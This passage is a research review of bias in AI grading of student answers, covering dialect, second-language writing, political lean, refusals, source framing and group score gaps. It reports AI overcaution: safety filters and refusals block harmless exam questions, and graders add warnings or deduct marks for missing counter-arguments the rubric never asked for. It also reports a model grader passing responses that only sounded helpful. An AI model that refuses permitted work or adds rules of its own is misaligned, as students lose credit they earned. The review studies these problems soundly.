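- "done" for "did", as in "He done more than Andre" (139)
- "be" for something habitual, as in "Sometimes they be $20" (52)

For each answer, a researcher wrote a second version that changed only that feature to standard English. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4, using a rubric adapted from a widely used mathematics curriculum, with no mention of dialect. The originals averaged 0.02 points lower than the standardised versions (p = 0.71). The 95% interval runs from 0.13 points lower to 0.09 points higher, so there could be a small penalty, but one far smaller than the loss for informal essays.

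This swap test on an indirect cue shows how hard such tests are to get right. One student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in the dialect means nobody can pay more than $12. The standardised version means anyone can pay more than $12, so a difference in score between the two wouldn't measure the effect of dialect. One faulty pair in 394 would hardly move the average, but it could distort a test with only 20 answers.

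The team then tried a second prompt that listed the four features and told GPT-4o not to grade students on their use of African American English. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and by 0.26 for the standardised versions. This looks like an easy fix for dialect bias, and the team considers it promising.

The second prompt also changed the rubric. In the first prompt, a 4 required complete and correct work "with complete explanation or justification". The second prompt left those words out, so a correct answer with a thin explanation could now fit the description of a 4, although it still fitted that of a 3. That alone might have raised scores, and it would explain why the standardised answers gained almost as much as the originals. Many of the standardised answers still contained other dialect features, so the dialect instruction might have raised their scores too, and the experiment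 can't separate the two causes.

Only the extra 0.08 points for the originals might be specific to dialect. The paper doesn't test whether that difference is larger than chance would produce, and under the second prompt the originals and the standardised versions still scored about the same (p = 0.63). Running four prompts on the same answers, with and without the dialect instruction and with and without the demand for an explanation, could separate the two effects. Until then, the 0.34 should not be quoted as the benefit of naming the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues' result suggests that naming it could backfire, although their prompts didn't tell the models to ignore it.

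### Why the two results differ

The two studies roughly agree on mathematics. The apparent conflict is between the results for essays and those for mathematics. One reason to expect a difference is that it is easy to tell whether an algebra step is right whatever the wording, while the quality of an argument is a matter of judgement, which the wording may influence.

Jadhav and colleagues also changed more of the text, rewriting whole answers, while Siedahmed and colleagues changed only one feature. One of the standardised answers in the Siedahmed study still contains "hudred thousand" and an incomplete sentence, so the study compared non-standard English with slightly less non-standard English. That makes a penalty harder to detect, because if GPT-4o marked down non-standard writing in general, it would have marked down both versions.

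The starting scores also matter. The invented answers deserved between 7 and 10 out of 10, so their scores had plenty of room to fall. The real mathematics answers averaged about 1.4 out of 4, and an answer that gets a 1 for a major error can only fall to 0, which the rubric reserved for students who hadn't tried.

Siedahmed and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on essays, which one of them had worked on. In those experiments, GPT-4 did show bias against African American English. The bias shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers described the dialect and asked the model to treat the essays as if students had been told to write in their own voice. This fits the idea that essay grading is more prone to dialect bias than mathematics grading.

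### Short explanations in science and other subjects

Most short-answer questions fall somewhere between an algebra problem and an argumentative essay. The closest evidence on such questions comes from *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), which used 116 real answers, averaging 35 words, by 14- and 15-year-olds in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut can't hear a colleague shouting in space but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch. A physics education expert scored each answer from 0 to 2 for understanding and, separately, from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling.

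GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and nine smaller scoring systems then scored the same answers for understanding. All eleven were more likely to give too low a score when the language was weaker, though not every system's link was statistically significant. Each step down the language scale multiplied the odds of an underestimate by between 1.3 and 3.9, depending on the system. If 10% of students at one language level got too low a score, the figure one level down would be about 13% with the mildest system and 30% with the worst. Better language didn't lead to overestimates as consistently, so the problem was mostly that weak writers lost credit.

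The study didn't manipulate the language of the answers, so it can't prove that wording caused the errors. The same expert also supplied both sets of scores. A second expert agreed closely on about a third of the answers, but if both experts were lenient towards clumsy explanations, the graders would look harsh by comparison. The study also covers only one question in one language. Still, these are real short answers, and the pattern is what we would expect if graders treat polished writing as a sign of understanding.

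In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) found much less sensitivity to wording. They tested a system that scores roughly 54-word answers about how a student would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel in a group project. GPT-5 models check each answer for features of a good answer, such as a way to resolve the conflict, and a formula fitted to human marks converts those features into a score from 1 to 5.

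Randomly altering 30% of the characters, which makes a sentence barely legible, lowered the average score by only 0.13 points. Rewriting answers from a tenth-grade reading level to roughly a fifth-grade one lowered it by 0.11. The simplest versions scored 0.22 points lower, but they were about a fifth shorter and may have left out some content.

Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and findings on simple standard English may not apply to dialect or slang. Even so, the result shows that a grader doesn't have to mark down plain or misspelled writing. The contrast with the informal essays may come from the newer models, the kind of rewriting, or scoring specific features instead of overall quality. The last explanation would be the most useful to a teacher, but nobody has tested these differences separately.

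### Students who write in more than one language

Students writing in a second language may use non-native phrasing, like the kind Jadhav and colleagues invented, or borrow a word when they don't know the English one. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) simulated second-language writing in 5,875 real essays by students in grades 7 to 10. A program inserted spelling errors, Spanish nouns ("Tierra" for "Earth"), similar-looking words ("océano" for "ocean") or mixed phrases ("en la Earth"), changing between 20% and 80% of the words or phrases eligible for each change. GPT-4o, instructed to judge content and ignore language errors, scored the essays out of 100 before and after the changes.

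To allow for random error, the team also had GPT-4o score each unchanged essay a second time. The altered essays generally scored lower than the unchanged essays did in that second scoring, and the gap grew with the number of changes. Spelling errors lowered scores the most, partly because of the study's design. Any word can be misspelled but only nouns can be replaced with Spanish nouns, so "20%" meant many more changes for spelling.

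The altered essays also got less predictable scores. Among the weakest quarter of essays, with 40% of the possible similar-looking words changed, one went from 15 to 60 and another from 45 to 0. These are the most extreme cases out of 1,767, and the paper doesn't list the extremes when the unaltered essays were scored a second time. But the overall spread of score changes was also wider in almost every condition. If that carries over to real students, multilingual writers' marks would depend more on luck than their classmates' marks. That is unfair even when the average penalty is close to zero, and an average swap effect would not detect it.

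Real bilingual students don't replace words at random, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The evidence on second-language writers is mixed. Feser and Tschisgale cite one study in which models gave more weight to language than human markers did, and another that found no difference in content-scoring accuracy between native and non-native writers. Non-native phrasing could also let a model guess a student's first language, which would be a separate source of bias.

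### When language is part of the target skill

A deduction for language is fair if the question is meant to measure language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) concerns essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a second language that is meant to assess the writing itself, so grammar should count. A grader could still be biased by giving different scores to a Korean speaker and a German speaker whose English is equally good. The study therefore checks whether accuracy varies by first language, and whether any difference holds at different levels of proficiency.

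Walsh and Ivan make the same distinction. Vocabulary and sentence structure count in a language test, but their test measures skills such as teamwork, so those features shouldn't affect the score.

Many school subjects are less clear-cut, because some of the vocabulary is part of the content. A physics student who writes "heat" for "temperature" may have made a physics mistake. But a student who writes that the voice "goes through the helmets because they are touching" has explained half of the astronaut question without the word "medium". Taking off a mark for the missing word is reasonable if the course taught it and the question asks for it, but not if the question asks only for an explanation. Feser and Tschisgale's language scale includes the use of appropriate scientific vocabulary, so another teacher might legitimately take off marks for some of what they call weak language.

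An English teacher can reasonably deduct marks for not using standard English in a formal letter, provided that students know it is being assessed. But the dialect phrasing "They be similar" isn't a mistake in mathematics. Many English teachers would also mark down slang in an argumentative essay, so some of the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found would be defensible in their classes. In the experiment, though, the prompt ruled out those deductions. If a teacher gives a grader the same instruction and tells students that only their ideas count, their marks could still depend on how they write.

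## Sensitive subjects in questions and answers

Some short-answer questions are about race, religion, gender, colonial history, party politics, abuse or illness. Others sound neutral but lead students to reveal something private, such as a parent's drinking in an answer about sleep and health. Answers on these subjects often show which side a student takes, and AI companies train their models to treat the subjects with special care. Either could affect a score that should depend only on the target skill.

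No published study seems to have given a model short answers on sensitive subjects that differ only in standpoint and compared the scores. Researchers have measured models' political opinions, how often models refuse sensitive requests, and how far they agree with political statements, but any conclusion about grading drawn from such tests is an inference. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) similarly criticizes research on political bias in general for relying on abstract questionnaires designed for people instead of tasks that people use models for.

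### Views that the grader shares

A model with a political lean may rate arguments on its own side as more convincing and resolve doubts in their favor. Partly correct answers leave the most room for this bias.

Most models seem to lean left on American political questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested the models behind the main chatbots for the Washington Post, using questions designed by researchers. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers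 still outnumbered them. According to AInauten's summary of the test, the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, though Gemini usually included one. The measured lean also depends on the wording and language of the prompt, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector.

The results of the companies' own tests look better, partly because those tests measure something else. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to defend Democratic healthcare policy and another to defend the Republican alternative. A model counted as even-handed if it helped equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions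 of one model released in September, gives a score of 98.3%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports bias scores from 0 (no bias) to 1 on about 500 questions. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which averaged 0.138. Bias appeared mostly on emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Students also write emotionally charged answers, so a grader might react to an answer's tone as well as its political position, though nobody knows whether the tone would raise or lower the grade.

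None of these tests involves a model grading a student's answer with a rubric. A teacher with strong political views can grade fairly, and a model that offers left-leaning arguments unprompted in 30-word responses might still credit a conservative answer that makes the required point. A model that writes two good essays on request could also be biased when grading other people's essays.

The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's use of models to grade the political responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. So models can apply written criteria to political text fairly consistently. But two graders with the same lean would also agree with each other. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes GPT-5 sometimes passing a pair in which one response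 sounded helpful but never did the requested task. A grader that makes the same mistake with students would reward a neutral tone over an answer to the question.

The teacher's own politics could also affect grading. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 American users ask the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift is small, the analysis is preliminary, and the questions were about elections, not student work. Still, ChatGPT may grade slightly differently for two teachers who use the same rubric but have different chat histories. A teacher can avoid this by switching memory off.

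### Expected words and balancing caveats

A grader may also look for the style its developer trained it to use when discussing politics. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus. Anthropic's test counts how often a response includes an opposing view, even if only through words like "however" and "although"; Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time. OpenAI's test penalises a response that emphasises one side when the user didn't ask for a one-sided explanation.

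These are reasonable standards for a chatbot's own replies, but applying them to a student's answer adds criteria that aren't in the rubric. Suppose a question asks for two arguments that supporters of the death penalty make, and a student gives two. The answer is complete. If a grader comments "good, but does not consider the opposing view" and takes off a point, it penalizes the student for leaving out something the question didn't ask for. No study seems to have measured how often this happens, and a clear instruction may be enough to prevent it.

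Vocabulary could matter in the same way. A student who writes "slaves" where the reference answer has "enslaved people", or "committed suicide" where current guidance prefers "died by suicide", has usually made the same factual point. Students pick up such terms from older textbooks, relatives, period sources and other languages, so deducting marks for them would probably affect some groups more than others. Unless the question tests the term, a teacher can correct it in a comment without changing the score.

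In a press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, Germani and Spitale, two researchers at the University of Zurich, suggest keeping a model focused on content by having it score a text on evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments. Structured criteria are probably better than none, but the last of these can easily introduce a requirement for balance. A teacher who copied all four into a short-answer rubric would take marks from every student who answered a one-sided question correctly, for omitting counter-arguments.

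### Refusals, filters and softened assessments

Two mechanisms can stop a grader from scoring an answer. The model may decline because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. Or a *safety filter*, a separate program that scans the model's input or output, may block the request or pass it to another model.

Recent models rarely refuse outright. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on acceptable requests about sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them through the API, the connection that other software uses, and 0.34% in Anthropic's own chat app. For harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, the rates were 0% through the API and 0.45% in the app, and for disordered eating they were zero in both. In a separate set of political requests, it refused 2.1% through the API, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, but that set includes requests for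 persuasion and jokes, which a grader doesn't get.

Anthropic ran these tests without its production filters, which have caused the problems. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of its benchmark tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, got hard errors on ordinary college exam questions, including which senses are chemical and how muscles recover after intense exercise. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards and warned that its cybersecurity filters would still block some harmless uses.

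Those filters target weapons and hacking, so they are most likely to affect students who explain how a virus spreads or how a password attack works. The low refusal rates are more relevant to answers that quote a racist poster or describe abuse, and they suggest that this one developer's models would rarely refuse to grade such answers.

A blocked answer can still lead to an unfair score. A script that records an error as 0 would give a student no credit for a correct answer. If the script falls back to another model instead, the problem is harder to notice because the answer still gets a score. At the 8% rate, a different model, with its own level of strictness, would grade two or three answers in a class of 30.

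Refusal rates also don't show when a grader assesses an answer badly because its subject is sensitive. A student asked how Nazi propaganda dehumanised Jews might reply that posters compared them to lice, which is correct and the kind of detail a history teacher wants. A grader could lower the score for "inappropriate language", or give the right score but write a paragraph of warnings instead of useful comments. A refusal test would count the request as answered in both cases.

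The *System Card* reports a faint sign of such avoidance. On a standard test of social stereotypes, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to reply that the answer could not be determined when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. The bias score was under 1%, so if the same tendency carries over to grading, students would rarely lose marks for correctly reporting an uncomfortable difference between groups.

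### Answers that disclose personal experience

A psychology question might ask for one effect of long-term stress on memory. One student writes that stressed people find it harder to remember what they have just read. Another writes, "When my dad was ill I'd read a page and it was gone." Both earn the point if the rubric accepts an applied example.

A grader could depart from this by raising the score out of something like sympathy, or by lowering it because the answer reads as an anecdote. It might also respond to the distress instead of the psychology. Anthropic trains Claude to meet expressions of distress with empathy and to point people towards helplines, friends or professionals. That is sensible in a chat with the person concerned, but a grading reply usually goes to the teacher.

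How a model handles sensitive subjects also depends on the software used to access it. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% in Anthropic's app, which adds its own safety instructions. These conversations didn't involve grading, but school grading tools often use the API, so a teacher who has seen careful replies in the app can't assume the tool will be as careful.

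The study of adolescents' answers from a mental-health trial can't show whether disclosure changes a score, because all of that writing was personal. A swap test could show this by rewriting the same content in the third person ("a boy whose father was ill") and comparing the scores. Whatever the score, a person needs to see any disclosure of abuse or self-harm, and a teacher who reads only the marks will miss it.

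### One culture's account as the model answer

When the teacher supplies no model answer, the grader has to rely on an account of the subject it learned in training, and many sensitive questions have more than one. The events of 1857 in India are a mutiny in some textbooks and a war of independence in others. If students are asked what happens to the bread at communion, a Catholic may write that it becomes the body of Christ, and a Baptist that it is a symbol. If the question is what Christians believe, both answers describe a real Christian belief, and a grader that accepts only one of them is making a mistake.

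Related tests suggest the risk is real. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave seven models legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries and measured how unevenly the models analysed them. Every model was more uneven on the main country pairs than on the control pairs. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as similar to the left-leaning majority on economic and social questions but distinctive on geopolitics. Anthropic's even-handedness test focuses on American politics, so a teacher in Lagos or Delhi can learn little from a score of 98% about how Claude would grade an answer on partition or colonial rule.

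### The same statement with a different author

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), later published in *Science Advances*, provides the best-known evidence on how a model's assessment of a sensitive text depends on its author. OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare systems, media freedom, Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

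Without an author, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for every model, and most for Deepseek Reasoner, the Chinese one, by 6.2 percentage points. On international politics the drops were much larger for two of the models:

| Model | Change in agreement, "a person from China" against no author |
|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
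| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

In some extreme cases, naming the author's country reduced a high score to zero. Deepseek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwanese independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement supporting universal public healthcare at 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA".

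Germani and Spitale think the models do this because they associate people with their government's views and mark a statement down when it doesn't fit, not out of hostility to Chinese people. The healthcare example supports this explanation, and so do the results on Gaza, where Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more (1.2 points) with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less (1.5 points) with those attributed to Americans.

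A teacher might worry that a model will mark down a student who disagrees with her home country's government. That penalty would depend on the combination of who she is and what she argues, so a swap test averaged over many subjects could miss most of it, much as the 6-point overall drop hides the 24-point one.

However, the study measured agreement rather than grades. A model's agreement rating for a statement attributed to a Chinese author may partly reflect how plausible it is that a Chinese author would say it. A rubric with specific points leaves less room for that confusion. The statements were also written by AI, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

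Removing the nationality should remove this effect, but not every disagreement over Taiwan. With no author given, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement averaged 92% with its own statements on Taiwan and 56% with Grok 2's. This is not a swap test, because the two sets of statements differed in content, but it shows that the view expressed can lower agreement even when the model isn't told who holds it.

### Two answers from opposed standpoints

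Suppose a history question asks for three ways in which Britain's railway policy affected colonial India. The rubric gives one point each for cheaper transport that increased exports, faster movement of troops, and the use of Indian taxes to guarantee investors' returns. One student begins, "The railways were there to rob India." The other begins, "The railways were Britain's best gift to India." They continue:

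| Creditable point | Critical answer | Approving answer | Fair score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | "Crops went cheaply to the ports, so more left the country." | "Farmers could send crops to the ports cheaply and sell more abroad." | 1 |
| Troops | "Soldiers could arrive fast and crush any revolt." | "Soldiers could arrive fast and restore order." | 1 |
| Guarantee | "Indian taxes made sure British shareholders never lost out." | "Indian taxes guaranteed the shareholders' returns, which got the lines built." | 1 |

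Both answers deserve 3 out of 3. Their opening sentences should neither gain nor lose points, because the rubric has no criterion for the student's opinion of the policy.

A grader could mark the two answers differently in several places. If the model answer says "strengthened colonial control", then "crush any revolt" matches it more closely than "restore order", although both describe troops arriving by train. A grader might reject the approving student's third point because it presents the guarantee as a benefit, or deduct a point for ignoring exploitation without requiring the critical student to mention any advantages. If the model answer came from a textbook that treats the railways as modernisation, the same errors could lower the critical student's mark instead.

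If a grader penalizes a viewpoint that is more common in one group, that group will lose more points on average. Suppose the grader wrongly withholds one point from 30% of approving answers and from no critical ones. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B write approving answers, group A loses an average of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 points and group B loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The gap is 0.12 points out of 3, whether or not the grader sees students' names.

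A grader can treat different standpoints fairly and still mark false claims wrong. If the approving student had written that British taxpayers covered the guarantee, that would be false and the student would lose the third point. A question can also test balance. If it asked whether the railways were good for India, with a fourth point for considering the other side, both students would get 3 out of 4.

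## Gaps between groups when model scores are compared with human marks

Swap tests and invented answers can isolate one cause of bias, but they can't show how much all the causes together lower the scores of a group of real students. To measure that, researchers compare the gap between groups in model scores with the gap in human marks on the same student work. They look up each writer's group separately, so the model doesn't need to see any details about the students.

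Few studies of automated scoring test whether it is fair. Li, Kurimchak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI*, reviewed 107 studies published since January 2023. Of these, 55% mentioned fairness, but only 11.2%, about twelve studies, tested it. The criteria for passing a fairness test also vary. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (2026) requires, among other things, that no group get systematically higher or lower scores from the AI than from human raters. This requirement mixes bias with severity, because an AI that scored every group lower than human raters by the same amount would also fail.

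### Asian American students in the ETS study

The best-known result comes from a 2024 study by Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, a large American testing organisation. They had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12, which expert raters had already scored from 1 to 6. GPT-4o got the same scoring guide as the raters, but no graded examples and no information about the students.

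The Hechinger Report, based on a draft of the study, reported that GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human graders. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from the humans and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a difference of about 1.1 points. The difference was about 0.9 points each for White, Black and Hispanic students. Jill Barshay, who wrote the article, put the extra penalty for Asian American students at a quarter of a point.

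Barshay wondered whether high achievement explained the gap. Asian American students were the strongest writers in the set, and GPT-4o hardly ever gave anyone a high mark. Humans awarded 732 sixes and GPT-4o awarded three. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that humans had given a 5. The reported averages fit her explanation closely. Suppose GPT-4o kept only two-thirds of each essay's distance above the lowest mark:

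GPT-4o average = 1 + ⅔ × (human average − 1)

A human average of 3.7 then becomes 2.8, and 4.3 becomes 3.2, matching the reported figures. A grader that compressed everyone's marks this way would produce the whole Asian American gap even if it responded only to the quality of the essays. Hiding the students' names would not restore the marks they lost, but stretching the scale back out would.

The rule fits Black and Hispanic students less well. Their human averages were lower, so squeezing should have lowered their marks by fewer points than it did for Asian American students, and GPT-4o's marks should have stayed a higher percentage of the human ones. In the comments under the article, a reader calculated that GPT-4o's marks were 73% of the human marks for Black and Hispanic students, 75% for Asian American students and 77% for white students. This is one reader's arithmetic, but it suggests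 that the gap for Black and Hispanic students, which got less attention, may be the more worrying one.

Johnson and Zhang don't know what caused the difference. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that GPT-4o can partly infer a student's first language from an essay, so a guess about the writer could have contributed. But Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that language models struggle to predict race from writing samples.

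Older scoring systems erred in the opposite direction. ETS's e-rater tended to inflate the scores of English-test essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human raters could see were off-topic. A BERT-based system from a 2021 competition also scored Asian Americans' open answers about a reading passage higher than humans did.

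*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) later found much smaller differences when it compared the scoring errors of eight models on essays by Asian and non-Asian writers. The two groups' errors were close for every model except OLMo 2, although several models showed differences of up to 5% on two types of essay, commentaries and suggestions. Unlike GPT-4o in the ETS study, these models saw graded examples first, which may have kept them from using too narrow a range of scores. Nobody seems to have repeated the ETS test with a model released in 2026, so the quarter-point figure is still based on one model and one prompt from 2024.

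### Comparing work of the same quality

Marks pulled towards the middle can create a group gap in short answers too. The biology study by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues examines fairness between subgroups defined by answer quality, not demographics. At the ends of the scale, errors can go in only one direction. On a question about anaemia, Claude Opus 4.5 credited an average of 5.6 ideas in answers that, according to the expert, contained none of the ten. In answers that contained all ten, it missed an average of 2.2. Such errors favour whichever group writes more weak answers.

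Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing students who got the same human mark. Feser and Tschisgale had to do this in their study of explanations of sound in space, which were scored from 0 to 2. A grader can't overestimate an answer that deserves a 2 or underestimate one that deserves a 0. Students with better language also tended to understand more physics (a correlation of 0.50), so their scores left more room for underestimates. Without adjusting for the expert's score, Feser and Tschisgale would have overstated good writers' risk of being underestimated and understated the penalty for weak writers.

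Matching students on human marks is flawed because those marks contain random error. If two students each get a 4 from one marker, but the first belongs to a group that averages 5 and the second to a group that averages 3, the first student's mark is more likely to be too low and the second's too high. An accurate grader would tend to score the first student higher, which would look like bias against the second student's group. The ETS draft included a separate set of differences adjusted for this error.

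### Null results from short answers and tutoring

*Is GPT-4 fair?* (Rodrigues, Xavier and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to short answers. GPT-4 was more lenient than the human graders, but by about the same amount for students from different demographic groups. It was also consistent across subjects and across levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require. This setting is closer to most teachers' use than the ETS essays are, and the result is reason to doubt that a prompted model always penalises some group. However, the model is now several generations old, and failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the groups are large.

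They often aren't. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (2026), a review of research on language models that assess second-language learners, found nine studies with subgroup analyses and a median of 34 people per group. If the differences between grader and marker have an SD of one point, two groups of 34 give the gap only to within about half a point either way:

1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/34) ≈ 0.48

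A study that size would usually miss a quarter-point gap like the one in the ETS study that made news. Of the four studies in the review that looked for bias in the scores themselves, two found no significant difference and two found that scoring severity differed for less proficient learners.

The same caution applies to UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*. UPchieve, an American nonprofit offering free online tutoring, had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read transcripts of maths tutoring sessions and estimate each student's standardised test score on a scale of 0 to 1400. It then compared the estimates with scores from a real test taken within a week of the session. Neither model showed a statistically significant difference between racial groups, and UPchieve concluded that its tests "suggest AI models do not bias scores across different racial groups".

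That conclusion is too strong for such a small sample. UPchieve had 66 suitable transcripts, and its published statistics imply that the main tests used only about 46 of them, spread over five racial groups, or about nine per group. The averages for Black and White students were similar. But the average for Hispanic and Latine students was about 7% below the White average, the average for students who were both Black and Latine was about 15% below it, and Asian students had the lowest average. Any of these differences could be real or due to chance.

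UPchieve's reading of the transcripts may be more useful than its statistics. It found that the models tended to treat students as bad at maths if they said they were, whether or not it was true. That would lower scores for students who have learned to be modest about their abilities. A short answer that begins "I'm probably wrong, but" could lose marks for the same reason.

### An engineering course in Chile

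*Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment* (Carú and Calderón, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The tool had graded 55 students on an information systems course at a Chilean university. Carú and Calderón had built it by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, on 1,240 past assignments graded by experienced instructors. It had no access to demographic details. On the Chilean scale of 1 to 7, the 23 women averaged 5.82 and the 32 men 6.61, so the women's grades were 12% lower.

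This difference in grades can't show bias without human averages for the same work. If blind markers had given the women 5.8 and the men 6.6, the tool would have added nothing to the difference. If they had given both groups 6.4, the tool would have produced the whole 0.79-point difference. Carú and Calderón had two instructors mark 124 pieces of work blind, and the tool's marks differed from theirs by an average of 0.42 points, but the paper doesn't break that comparison down by gender.

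The 12% estimate is also unstable. The difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.032) but not after a correction for the study's three main comparisons (p = 0.096). The paper also reports an effect of 0.48 SD, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.9 SD, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The result for Indigenous students is about the tool's comments and is based on six students. Two instructors, working blind, rated how closely the comments followed the rubric, from 1 to 5. Comments to Indigenous students averaged 2.9, and comments to everyone else averaged 3.8. With six students, changing a single rating from 1 to 5 would move the average by 0.67 points, which is most of the difference. One student reported using terms from Mapudungun, the Mapuche language, to describe cyclical time, and said that the system ignored them "as if they were errors".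 That is worth investigating, but we can't tell from one report how often such things happen.

### When the human marks are biased

Even a large study with careful matching takes the human marks as correct. Suppose two groups write equally good answers that all deserve 7 out of 10, but the marker takes half a point from group B for writing in dialect. Two graders then score the same answers:

| | Group A | Group B | Group gap against human marks |
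|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 7.0 | 7.0 | |
| Human marks | 7.0 | 6.5 | |
| Grader that copies the marker | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Grader that scores only content | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 in B's favour |

The first grader passes the test even though it repeats the marker's bias, and the second fails because it corrects that bias. If the marker was instead right and group B's answers deserved 6.5, the human marks, both graders' scores and both gaps would be the same, but the second grader would be the biased one. No calculation from these marks alone can show which case is true.

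The same problem arises with real marks. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* cautions that when human raters give Black students lower marks, the reason may be inequality in American schooling and not rater bias alone. In the e-rater case, the humans were probably right, because they noticed that the memorised paragraphs were off-topic. Feser and Tschisgale cite several studies in which science teachers' marks for content depended partly on students' language. If the expert in their own study was also slightly influenced by language, the graders' penalty for weak language would be larger than the study measured.

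Averaging the marks of several blind markers reduces random error and the effect of any one marker's quirks, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If all five markers take half a point off an answer for being in dialect, the average mark is also half a point lower.

Expert-agreed scores have a similar limit, because experts who trained on the same scheme, as in the sound study, may have learned the same blind spots. Their agreement is more convincing when they come from different backgrounds, at least one of them knows the dialect or culture concerned, and they must cite the words in the answer that earn each point.

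Later test results offer a way to check a grader without relying on human marks. If students from two groups get the same score from a grader but one group does better on a later test of the same material, the grader was probably underrating that group. UPchieve's use of a standardised test was a good idea for this reason, despite the small sample. A test that requires little writing is especially useful for detecting whether a grader penalises students for their language. But such a test may measure a different skill from the original question, and it can be biased too. Students also learn at different rates between the original question and the later test, especially if a low grade put some of them in a slower class.

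### How past marks shape new scores

*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) distinguishes a scoring program trained on marked essays, which may reproduce bias in those marks, from a prompted language model, which may reproduce bias from its general training text. In the paper's tests, the trained program generally showed larger group differences than GPT-4o-mini did. Huang and Wilson's *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) similarly found that, for English learners, a traditional scoring model differed more from human scores overall than language models did, though the language models showed subtler disparities.

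Carú and Calderón suspect that their tool learned to favor concise, technical writing, because 78% of the high-scoring assignments in its training data were written that way. This is plausible, but it depends on how many of the low-scoring assignments were written the same way. If that share was also 78%, the style was not associated with high grades in the training data.

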